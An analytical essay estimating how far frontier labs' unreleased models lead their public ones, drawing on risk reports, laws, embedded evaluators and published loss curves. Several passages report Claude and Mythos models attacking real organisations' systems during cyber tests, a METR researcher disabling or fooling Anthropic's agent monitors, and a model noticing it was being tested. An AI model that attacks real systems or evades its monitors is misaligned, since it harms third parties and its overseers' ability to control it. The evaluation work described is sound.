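Murati's remark fits the reasons to understate. It supported OpenAI's stated aim of letting the public get used to AI gradually, and might have calmed people who feared a secret system. But it also hurt OpenAI by undercutting Altman's and Scott's promises. Chen's remark had the opposite purpose of reassuring people that the company hadn't fallen behind. It proved accurate, even though Chen had a motive to exaggerate.

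Claims about policy are especially hard to correct for bias. An executive who calls for a slowdown has a reason to stress how powerful the internal models are, whether out of concern or because rules might hold back competitors. One who opposes regulation has a reason to describe the same models as ordinary products. If both sides agree on a fact, such as the existence of a much stronger model, that fact is more credible than either side's account of what the model means.

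Actions can be better evidence than words because they require a company to give more up. TechCentral's *Anthropic weighs new model launch to blunt OpenAI's Astra surge* (2026) reported on 21 September that Anthropic was considering a new model, only days after Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown. The two positions could be consistent, since releasing a finished model is different from training a stronger one. The report suggested that Anthropic had a product nearly ready, but gave no indication of how good it was. The six-week pretraining delay that Amodei announced in November would set Anthropic back against its rivals, so it is a stronger sign of concern than the September appeal. But the delay doesn't reveal how far ahead Anthropic's internal models were.

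## Safety reports, incidents and outside evaluators

Executives seldom disclose test scores for unreleased models, but safety documents sometimes include them because a developer can't explain a model's risks without describing what it can do. In 2026 these documents became one of the best public sources on unreleased models, although companies write them for regulators, customers and safety researchers.

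The usual safety document is the system card, which a developer publishes when it releases a model, so rivals can normally test the model by the time they read the card. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview without putting the model on general sale, the first time it had done so, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the card. Two months earlier, the company had published its first risk report. A risk report assesses a company's models together as of one date, so it can include models that only staff use. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

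### Model 2 in the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026*, published on 14 August, covers the company's models as of 15 July and discloses two unreleased ones, Model 1 and Model 2. Mowshowitz notes that Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic did not expect to use it widely. Model 2 was the company's most capable model as of 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, quotes Anthropic as rating Model 2 better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others and slightly better overall. Anthropic said this improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

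The most informative numbers come from CoBench, a test that Anthropic built from problems its own engineers had solved. The model being tested gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date and has to work out what caused a problem. An AI model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Mowshowitz gives the scores as 50.3% for Mythos 5, 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 62.8% for Model 2.

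Mowshowitz describes CoBench as a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, but it covers only part of their work and doesn't test whether a model can decide which experiments are worth running. In its September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and possibly much more, so a model could reach 85% and still be unable to replace them. Anthropic also confirms in the card that Mythos 5 did somewhat worse than Mythos Preview.

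Model 2 closed more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5's score and the 85% mark. On the more general AECI, it led Mythos 5 by only 1.5 points. An analyst could call the model a large or a minor advance, depending on the test.

The AECI gap is very uncertain. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 a 95% interval from 156.3 to 165.5, which it calculated by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The gap between two models may be more certain than either score, because a refit can move both in the same direction. But scores also shift when Anthropic adds models to the index, as happens with Epoch AI's index. In the September card, Mythos 5.1 scores 2.5 points higher than Mythos 5. In a later fit, the gap is 4.7 points between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, which have the same weights as Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 respectively.

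CoBench also has problems. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, possibly in part because it tended to run shorter investigations, yet Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. A difference of a few points may therefore reflect a model's working habits.

Anthropic also left out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, according to Mowshowitz, which puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage. Suppose Mythos Preview and another model each solve 70 of 100 problems, and Anthropic removes 40 that Mythos Preview always solves. Mythos Preview then scores 30 out of 60, or 50%. If the other model solved only 32 of the removed problems, it scores 38 out of 60, or 63%. This effect could explain some of Model 2's eight-point lead over Mythos Preview. Model 2's lead of 12.5 points over Mythos 5 is probably a fairer measure.

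The report was already out of date when it appeared. On 15 July, Anthropic's hidden lead over its best public model, Fable 5, was about 1.5 AECI points. Opus 5 came out later that month, and it scores 1.3 points above Mythos 5 in the September card. By that measure, Model 2's general lead over the best public Claude had almost disappeared before outsiders learned that Model 2 existed. Model 2 may still have been much better at Anthropic's own engineering work.

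### Why Anthropic kept Model 2 in-house

Anthropic says it never meant to sell Model 2, which it described to Axios as one of "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Staff nevertheless used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, so an experimental model can evidently be in everyday use without being a candidate for release.

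Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may have been highly specialised for internal tasks. This fits its scores, which improved a lot on Anthropic's own engineering problems but little on a broad index. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic may have considered the model too dangerous to release, or feared that releasing it would speed up competitors.

There is little evidence that Anthropic withheld Model 2 for safety reasons. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* attributes the decision to concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity, but the OECD labels this text as AI-generated, and Anthropic gave Axios no such reason. Within weeks, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which scored higher than Model 2 on AECI. Model 2's general ability alone is therefore unlikely to have prevented its release, though it may have lacked the safeguards that a public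 model needs.

The research-advantage theory is harder to rule out. Anthropic may have built Model 2 as an experiment and then found that it was worth more if rivals didn't have it, so that theory and the company's explanation to Axios could both be true.

The report also raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, and Mowshowitz notes that the company also retroactively changed February's rating to "low". The higher rating is therefore not good evidence that Model 2 was far stronger than earlier models, and risk ratings are a poor guide to how capability has changed.

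### What the reports leave out

Outsiders can't rule out a model just because a risk report doesn't mention it. Anthropic says each report covers all its models at the time of publication, but the August report discusses only two unreleased models, and the company told Axios that it trains many. The report may also omit newer models, such as the unreleased one from August that Anthropic disclosed in December, because it was published a month after its coverage date.

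Anthropic also removes sensitive material. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, has a section on publication and redactions. Its February risk report includes a redacted appendix. In August, the company said it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI, but it withheld many of its early indicators of how much AI was speeding up its research, including most of the measurements behind this conclusion. A rival would learn more from the withheld measurements than from CoBench, because they might show how much models such as Model 2 help in practice.

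A safety report's conclusion can depend heavily on evidence outside the document. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report arguing that Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that it would likely disagree with that conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original report. It also considered evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it wanted surveys of more employees, with better wording and more finely graded answer options.

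Anthropic designed CoBench, chose the problems and set the 85% mark. Outsiders can't rerun the test because it uses the company's private code and messages. Anthropic was also less confident than before in its assessment of automated research, because its most concrete older tests no longer registered improvements. A much stronger model could score about the same as its predecessor on such tests.

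The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to govern Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the greater transparency but notes that risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

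It is still easy to believe that Model 2 exists, though readers have more reason to doubt the precise scores. Anthropic disclosed the model alongside several of its own mistakes, and Mowshowitz thinks the company could have withheld much of this information. The report also played down the size of the improvement, which a company trying to impress investors would be less likely to do.

### What incidents revealed

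Safety failures can also reveal unreleased models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a failure during testing, and two days later, on 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own cybersecurity tests. These dates come from a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. Anthropic found that Claude models had attacked real organisations' systems during tests. SiliconANGLE reports that three models were involved and that an unreleased one was responsible for one of the breaches.

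Anthropic's disclosure almost certainly came at the end of July, because a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar cites press coverage from 30 July. A later SiliconANGLE article dates the disclosure to June, before the review began. An analyst who relied on the June date could date the unreleased model at least a month too early.

The disclosure showed that Anthropic was testing an unreleased model, which could have been Model 1, Model 2 or an early version of a later product. The earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, though the unreleased model may not have caused it.

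The incident provides little evidence of how strong the unreleased model was. A successful break-in shows that a model can attack a particular target, but the target may have had weak defences. Released models had carried out similar attacks, so the unreleased model need not have been better than them.

Anthropic's response to the incidents revealed more about models in training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning on "pre-release models" for several weeks and had since resumed most of it. Outsiders could conclude that at least two models were in training and might have expected Anthropic's next releases to be late. But the system card for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, and Opus 5.5 came out the same month. The pause may have delayed either model, but it did not cause a long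 gap between releases.

Outside testers can make similar disclosures. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. Only selected partners could use the model directly, but the incident gave the public some information about how it behaved.

Incidents are a haphazard source for estimating a hidden margin because companies have to notice them first. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. A model that behaves well, or whose misbehaviour nobody catches, produces no incidents to report. A company that searches its records carefully may also appear to have more unreleased models than one that doesn't.

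### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so officials at the state's Office of Emergency Services may have learned about Model 2 from Anthropic's confidential quarterly summaries before the public did. But if Anthropic trained Model 2 with less than 10^26 FLOP, as it did with most of its 2026 releases, the law may not have covered it.

The public gets much less information. SB 53 requires a public report on a frontier model only when the developer makes it available to others, so the law did not require one for Model 2.

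SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers to get around controls. It may not cover a model breaking into another company's computers during a test. From 2027, the state is due to publish annual incident reports, but the information will be anonymous and combined, so it is unlikely to help anyone identify an unreleased model.

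New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer could file much the same summary in both states, in which case a second group of officials would read it but outsiders would learn nothing new.

Charnock and colleagues list the EU's code of practice alongside SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a source of private periodic reports. But the EU requires companies to submit a detailed report only once a model goes on the market, so the requirement may never apply to a model like Model 2. The EU's AI Act also exempts research and development on a model before its release. A company could argue that this exemption covers an internal model that does months of everyday coding work, though that may stretch the meaning of "development".

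Anthropic's risk report told the public more about Model 2 than any of these rules required. Another developer could comply fully without publishing anything about its internal models. Comparing the two companies by the number of unreleased models they had disclosed would mostly measure their openness.

### A proposal for fuller disclosure

At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common framework for what developers should disclose about models in internal use, covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For each category, they describe the benefits and risks of disclosure and ways to reduce the risks. Developers could use the framework for both public documents, such as system cards, and confidential reports to regulators.

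The August risk report contains something from each category. It gives Model 2's scores and describes what staff used the model for. According to Mowshowitz, it also explains that Anthropic first deployed Model 2 in places with better controls, after senior people reviewed it. Their review was much shorter than the one before a public release and relied mostly or entirely on tests of older checkpoints. The company itself may therefore know relatively little about a new model when staff start using it.

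The facts that would most help outsiders estimate a hidden margin are the date when staff began using a model and its scores on tests that anyone can run on public models. Outsiders could calculate the release lag directly from the date, and use the scores to measure the gap without guessing how CoBench relates to other benchmarks. Rivals could use the same facts to make the same estimate, so developers may prefer to give them to regulators immediately and to the public a few months later. The public would then learn what the margin had been, but would still have to estimate its current size.

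### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can check a developer's figures without making them public, but their access has often been brief. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR could use the model and see its reasoning for ten business days. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also drew on a source it could not disclose to estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities.

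METR ran three kinds of test itself. Mythos 5.1 did very well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but fell short of experts in open-ended research and in judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that it was probably more capable than any public model, particularly at tasks with clear measures of success. This comparison would help an analyst estimate how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones, but Anthropic published it in the system card that accompanied the release, when outsiders could already test Fable 5.1 for themselves.

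A METR researcher had already spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches for misbehaving AI agents, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming used to plan them. This work revealed more about Anthropic's security than about the strength of its models, but it showed that an outsider with internal access could find weaknesses that are hard to see from a finished report.

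In October 2026 Anthropic expanded the arrangement. Six METR staff received employee-like access, and Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compares them to examiners stationed inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Even narrow redactions can remove what a rival most wants to know. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment did this, but they left METR's conclusion about the pace of development public. That conclusion is more credible than Anthropic's word alone because METR had seen the evidence, but nobody else can check how METR reached it.

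OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, so access to one part of the company may not include its strongest model. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. With a two-month delay, a model that was unreleased when they studied it could be on sale before their findings appear.

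Evaluators could state, without giving exact scores, whether a company's best internal model is less than three ECI points ahead of its best public one, three to six points ahead, or more than six. Competitors could use this range to check their own estimates, and it would reveal little about training methods. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may also be able to judge which company has the better internal model, if its agreements allow staff to compare what they have seen.

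## What published training curves show about unreleased models

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of models they had not released, which let outsiders calculate a hidden margin from a company's own figures. For years they had had to infer it from dates, leaks and prices. On 22 November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 and of one unreleased model from that month. On 4 December Anthropic responded with the losses and AECI scores of its own models. Its charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. Model 2, which staff were already using in July, may not be among them.

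### OpenAI's curve

The losses and Anthropic's AECI scores below come from 机器之心, except for the two oldest losses, which come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column gives Epoch AI's public scores for the same models, from data that end in December 2025.

| OpenAI model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 | – | 118.6 |
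| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 0.91 | – | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 | – |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – | – |

The unreleased model's loss is 0.029 lower than that of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token, which was about 37% for GPT-3.5, 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48% for the unreleased model. The one-point gain over GPT-6.2 Astra represents about a ninth of the total fall in loss since GPT-3.5.

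The curve also hints at OpenAI's release lag. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI wrote in its post that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) guesses that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was GPT-6.2 Astra or shared its pretraining. That model produced the proof on 5 September, and overfeed.news lists GPT-6.2 Astra as available on OpenRouter on 18 November. If the guess is right, OpenAI had the pretrained model at least ten weeks before customers got a product based on it.

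### How many months is 0.029?

Dividing the gap in loss by the rate at which loss falls converts it to months of progress, as with ECI points. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted OpenAI's losses with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

0.029 ÷ 0.156 = 0.19 years, or 2.2 months

0.029 ÷ 0.022 = 1.32 years, or 15.8 months

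An analyst could therefore describe the same model as two months or sixteen months ahead of OpenAI's best product.

The slower rate is a poor guide to what 0.029 represents now because it averages one large step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, with a long period of little improvement. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

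Capability scores also favour the shorter estimate. If a given fall in loss were still worth as much capability as before 2026, OpenAI's ECI scores should have started rising much faster in February, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index, MCI. A 0.01 fall in loss has therefore come with a much smaller gain in capability than it used to. At 14 ECI points a year, 2.2 months of progress is 2.6 points, while 15.8 months would be 18 points. The smaller gain is much easier to reconcile with a steady ECI trend.

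Even the faster rate is uncertain. Techkoll reports that loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as it did before, depending on how METR fits the trend. With the earlier rate fixed at 0.022, the gap corresponds to 4.0 months at the low end of that range and 1.6 months at the high end.

METR also left the unreleased model out of its fit. OpenAI's chart plots released models by release date, but an unreleased model can only be plotted by evaluation date. Connecting the two kinds of point makes progress look faster than it was, because the last interval omits the wait between evaluation and release. If OpenAI releases the November model in late January 2027, its point will land almost exactly on METR's line.

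### Why did loss speed up without capability?

On 5 December three METR researchers suggested that models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use extra output. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a developer can train it to use them better without changing its pretraining. The ECI and MCI let models write as much as they need, so their scores reflect both abilities, while pretraining loss measures only prediction.

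Suppose that in 2025 better prediction from pretraining added 2 points to a company's ECI score and better use of long reasoning added 12, while in 2026 pretraining added 10 and long reasoning added 4. The total gain is 14 points in both years, though pretraining contributed five times as much in 2026. These figures are invented, and METR offers the idea only as a hypothesis, in a note it has reviewed less thoroughly than its reports.

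gw has a more ordinary explanation for the fall in loss itself. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. Once the problems were solved, the company could apply all the improvements it had saved up and use far more computing power at once. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the explanation to beat.

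If gw is right, the steep part of the curve is a period of catching up and may soon end. An analyst who extended it through 2027 would then overrate OpenAI's next internal models. Pachocki is more optimistic. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI thinks another burst of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027, and expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. To reach that range, loss would have to fall 0.032 to 0.052 below the unreleased model's, which is at least as large as the drop from GPT-6.2 Astra to the unreleased model.

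Part of the bend could also be measurement error. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, and that OpenAI acknowledged having little text to test on. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers worried that it had not corrected for this. Mowshowitz doubts that measurement error explains the bend. The tokenizer change came in 2024, so it could distort the earlier slope but wouldn't by itself create a bend in February 2026.

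### Anthropic's three unreleased models

Anthropic's figures are more useful for estimating a hidden margin because they include capability scores for the unreleased models. The table again uses 机器之心's figures. A Japanese report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives matching AECI scores for the three Sonnet models, though some are rounded.

| Claude model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
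| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| **Unreleased** | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
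| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| **Unreleased** | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| **Unreleased** | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The release date for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest product, comes from the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). 机器之心 put the release in September, about two months too early.

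The November model scores 6.9 points more than Fable 5.2, the best Claude that customers can use. Anthropic's own trend before Mythos Preview was 13.6 points a year, which would make the gap just over six months:

6.9 ÷ 13.6 = 0.51 years, or 6.1 months

Anthropic's models improved faster than that in 2026. Its public score rose by 9.5 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Counting from the middle of June, that is 4.8 months, or about 2 points a month:

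6.9 ÷ (9.5 ÷ 4.8) = 3.5 months

The commenter ptd used the same rate and got the same answer in a thread Lifland started (*Seth Lifland's Shortform*, 2026). Other reasonable slopes give somewhat different results.

| Slope | AECI points per year | 6.9 points in months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's record-holders before Mythos Preview | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | About 24 | 3.5 |
| METR's estimate since October 2025 | About 29 | 2.9 |
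| Unreleased models, August to November | About 42 | 2.0 |

The last row uses unreleased models, so it shows the pace inside Anthropic directly, regardless of what the company chose to release. But it relies on three models whose dates are known only to the month. If the first dates from 1 August and the last from 30 November, the rate is about 32 points a year and the gap is 2.6 months.

A more serious problem with the pre-Mythos slope is that the AECI scale has changed since Anthropic calculated it. Fable 5 scores 169.9 in the December chart, above the whole interval that Anthropic earlier gave for Mythos 5, which has the same weights. Different test settings may explain some of the difference, but dividing December's points by a slope from the spring probably overstates the lead.

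Analysts still disagree about how much Anthropic sped up. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph of AECI scores and finds that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well. If the old slope was 15 points a year, as METR earlier estimated, the new one is 24 points a year and the gap is about three and a half months.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024 and now covers the 2026 data, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, but at different times. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic followed in late 2025. On this view, the industry's long trend since 2024 mostly reflects OpenAI and is too slow for Anthropic's recent models. nostalgebraist also suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from a late move to large-scale reinforcement learning,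 where others credit AI coding agents. The cause doesn't affect the conversion, but it does affect whether the faster pace will last.

The models' dates give another estimate that doesn't require a slope. The unreleased August model scored lower than Fable 5.2, and the September model scored higher. If Anthropic had no other model in between, it first had something better than Fable 5.2 during September, two to three months before it published the chart. When customers got Fable 5.2, Anthropic had already had a better model for roughly six to ten weeks.

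The most reasonable estimate from these calculations is that Anthropic's hidden margin was about three months at the beginning of December. Six months is possible only if the older slope still applies. Lifland notes that the gap is about the same as the one between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and Aaron Staley replies in the thread that the November model is on trend. An Opus model that kept up the pace from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have reached about 185 by mid-November.

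### The same gap measured by loss

Anthropic's losses give a wider range of estimates. The November model's loss is 0.012 below Fable 5.2's. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.063 in 37 months, or 0.020 a year. At that rate, a drop of 0.012 would take seven months. Between the August and November unreleased models, the loss fell by 0.013 in about three months, and at that rate the same drop would take 2.8 months.

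Whether Anthropic's loss has started falling faster also depends on which models are compared. Between two released models, Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5.2 in November, it fell at a rate of only 0.022 a year, hardly faster than before. Replacing Fable 5.2 with the unreleased November model about doubles the rate, to 0.043. According to Techkoll, METR concluded in its update that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason is that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

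The August model's loss of 0.238 almost equals Fable 5.2's 0.237, yet Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 AECI points higher. Anthropic may have finished pretraining Fable 5.2, or a very similar model, by August and spent the next two or three months on reinforcement learning and safety work. But the similar losses could also come from two separate models.

### What loss leaves out

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on AECI. At 14 points a year, that gap is over a year of progress that doesn't appear in the loss. The difference came from reinforcement learning, which taught o1 to reason at length before answering. The two models are 14 points apart in Epoch AI's public scores, so the gap doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests.

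An analyst who ranks models by loss can get the order wrong. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, with a loss of 0.876 against 0.902, but o3 scores 12 points higher on AECI. The three Claude Sonnet models in the table have equal losses, but their AECI scores span 10.5 points.

Recent Claude models don't offer a stable exchange rate between the two measures either.

| Step | Fall in loss | Gain in AECI | Points per 0.001 of loss |
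|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 0.002 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 | 0.005 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Fable 5.2 to the unreleased November model | 0.012 | 6.9 | 0.6 |

Rounding makes the first row especially uncertain, because the true fall in loss could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.003. But even the row's lowest possible value is more than four times the value for the step from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2. Someone who knew only that a Claude model's loss had fallen by 0.012 could have predicted a gain anywhere from 4 to 28 points.

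Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of the progress in reasoning models with downloadable weights doesn't show up in loss. Among models with the same pretraining loss, newer ones scored higher on the ECI, and the score rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text. Ivanov isn't sure that it applies to closed models. If it does, roughly half of a developer's progress could be missing from its loss curve.

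This matters for OpenAI's unreleased model because its loss is the only published measurement. The model could be a base model that has had no reinforcement learning yet, in which case staff can't use it for much. It could also be a finished system whose later training improved as much as its pretraining, in which case 2.6 points would be too low. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan confirmed Anthropic uses its November model internally, and that model's AECI score includes any gains from reinforcement learning.

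Pachocki's reasons for preferring loss are still good. According to 机器之心, Pachocki prefers it because a single number covers many abilities, doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, and may warn of new abilities before anyone has written a test for them. A developer can also measure loss before starting reinforcement learning, which may be the risky stage. Kaplan accepts that loss is useful as an early warning but disagrees with Pachocki about making it a limit.

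Kaplan's main worry about a limit is that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. 机器之心 lists several ways to do it, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second training objective or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. By contrast, a company could lower its ECI score only by making its product worse or lying about the results. Published losses may therefore be most trustworthy now, before any rule depends on them.

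A limit on loss could also push companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, and their losses would then reveal even less about their hidden margins. Kaplan thinks this approach is more dangerous. In an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, Haiku 5.5, the smallest model in Anthropic's current generation, scored 3.19, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested.

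### Why the two companies' curves can't rank them

Losses reported by different companies can't be compared directly, because each company measured loss on its own private code, and some code is much easier to predict than other code. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313, less than half that of OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026, but nobody thinks Claude 1 is better.

Different tokenizers also make losses harder to compare. Suppose two models predict a line of code equally well, each with a total loss of 6. If one company's tokenizer splits the line into 8 tokens and the other's into 12, the first model has a loss of 0.75 per token and the second 0.50. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would correct for the tokenizers, but not for the different code.

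oaoage reports Kaplan's view that only the slopes are comparable. Even that needs care, since anything that doubles every loss also doubles the slope. It is safer to compare each company's recent slope with its own earlier one, which is how METR concluded that the bend was clearer at OpenAI.

AECI puts both companies' public models on one scale, and Fable 5.2 scores 3.0 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra. But 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. That difference could account for the whole lead, since extra computation alone raised GPT-5.5 Pro one to three ECI points above the ordinary GPT-5.5.

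The settings may also make Anthropic's margin look smaller than it is. If customers can't use Fable 5.2 in the configuration that scored 179.4, they get a weaker product, and the company's unreleased model is further ahead of it. ptd notes that Anthropic's system card gives Mythos 5.2 a score of 177.12, though it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards. Measured from that score, the margin would be 9.2 points, or nearly four months at METR's rate. ptd suspects that the two documents weight the tests differently, which would make this subtraction invalid.

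By Anthropic's figures, OpenAI's internal model would have had to beat its public one by more than 9.9 points to be better than Anthropic's internal model in November, or by more than 6.9 if the two companies' public models are really level. The faster loss slope implies a margin of about 2.6 points, which would put Anthropic ahead, while the slower slope implies 18, which would put OpenAI ahead. The slower slope fits the evidence badly, so Anthropic was probably ahead, but an unusually good round of reinforcement learning at OpenAI could have made up the difference without changing its model's loss.

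### What competitors learned, and who hasn't published

As Pachocki had expected, publishing helped competitors judge OpenAI's position. They learned that OpenAI's pretraining was improving quickly again after a long pause, and that the company had a better base model within weeks of releasing its best product. They could not place their own models on the curve without OpenAI's private code. Anthropic revealed more, because a rival that can run most of the benchmarks behind AECI can estimate how far its own models are from a score of 186.3.

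On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and every other frontier developer to publish their losses, even if outsiders couldn't compare them across companies at first. Anthropic did so four days later. Google had not done so by 5 December, when 机器之心 reported that people were asking it to, and Meta and SpaceXAI appear not to have published a comparable curve. Google's missing curve matters most, because Google DeepMind may have had as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates, and outsiders have no loss or capability score for its best internal model.

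Developers that offer their base models for download are partly an exception. Anyone can measure those models' losses on any text, as Ivanov did, and test several companies' models on the same text. But this works only after release, so it reveals nothing about those developers' unreleased models.

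## Whether the gap between internal and public models is growing

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was about seven AECI points ahead of anything its customers could use. One measurement doesn't show whether the gap is growing, but several writers argue that it will grow because internal models speed up research, developers gain by keeping their best models to themselves, and safety work and government pressure delay releases. If progress also speeds up, the same delay produces a larger gap.

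### Lag, capability gap and non-release

People who say the gap is growing may mean that customers wait longer for each model, that internal models are further ahead in ability, or that developers no longer intend to release their best models. The wait and the difference in ability are related:

capability gap ≈ points gained per month × release lag in months

If a laboratory gains 1 point a month and releases each model after three months, its internal model is 3 points ahead of its public one. If it starts gaining 2 points a month, the gap doubles to 6 points, even though the release delay is still three months. The gap also reaches 6 points if the laboratory keeps gaining 1 point a month but the delay doubles to six months.

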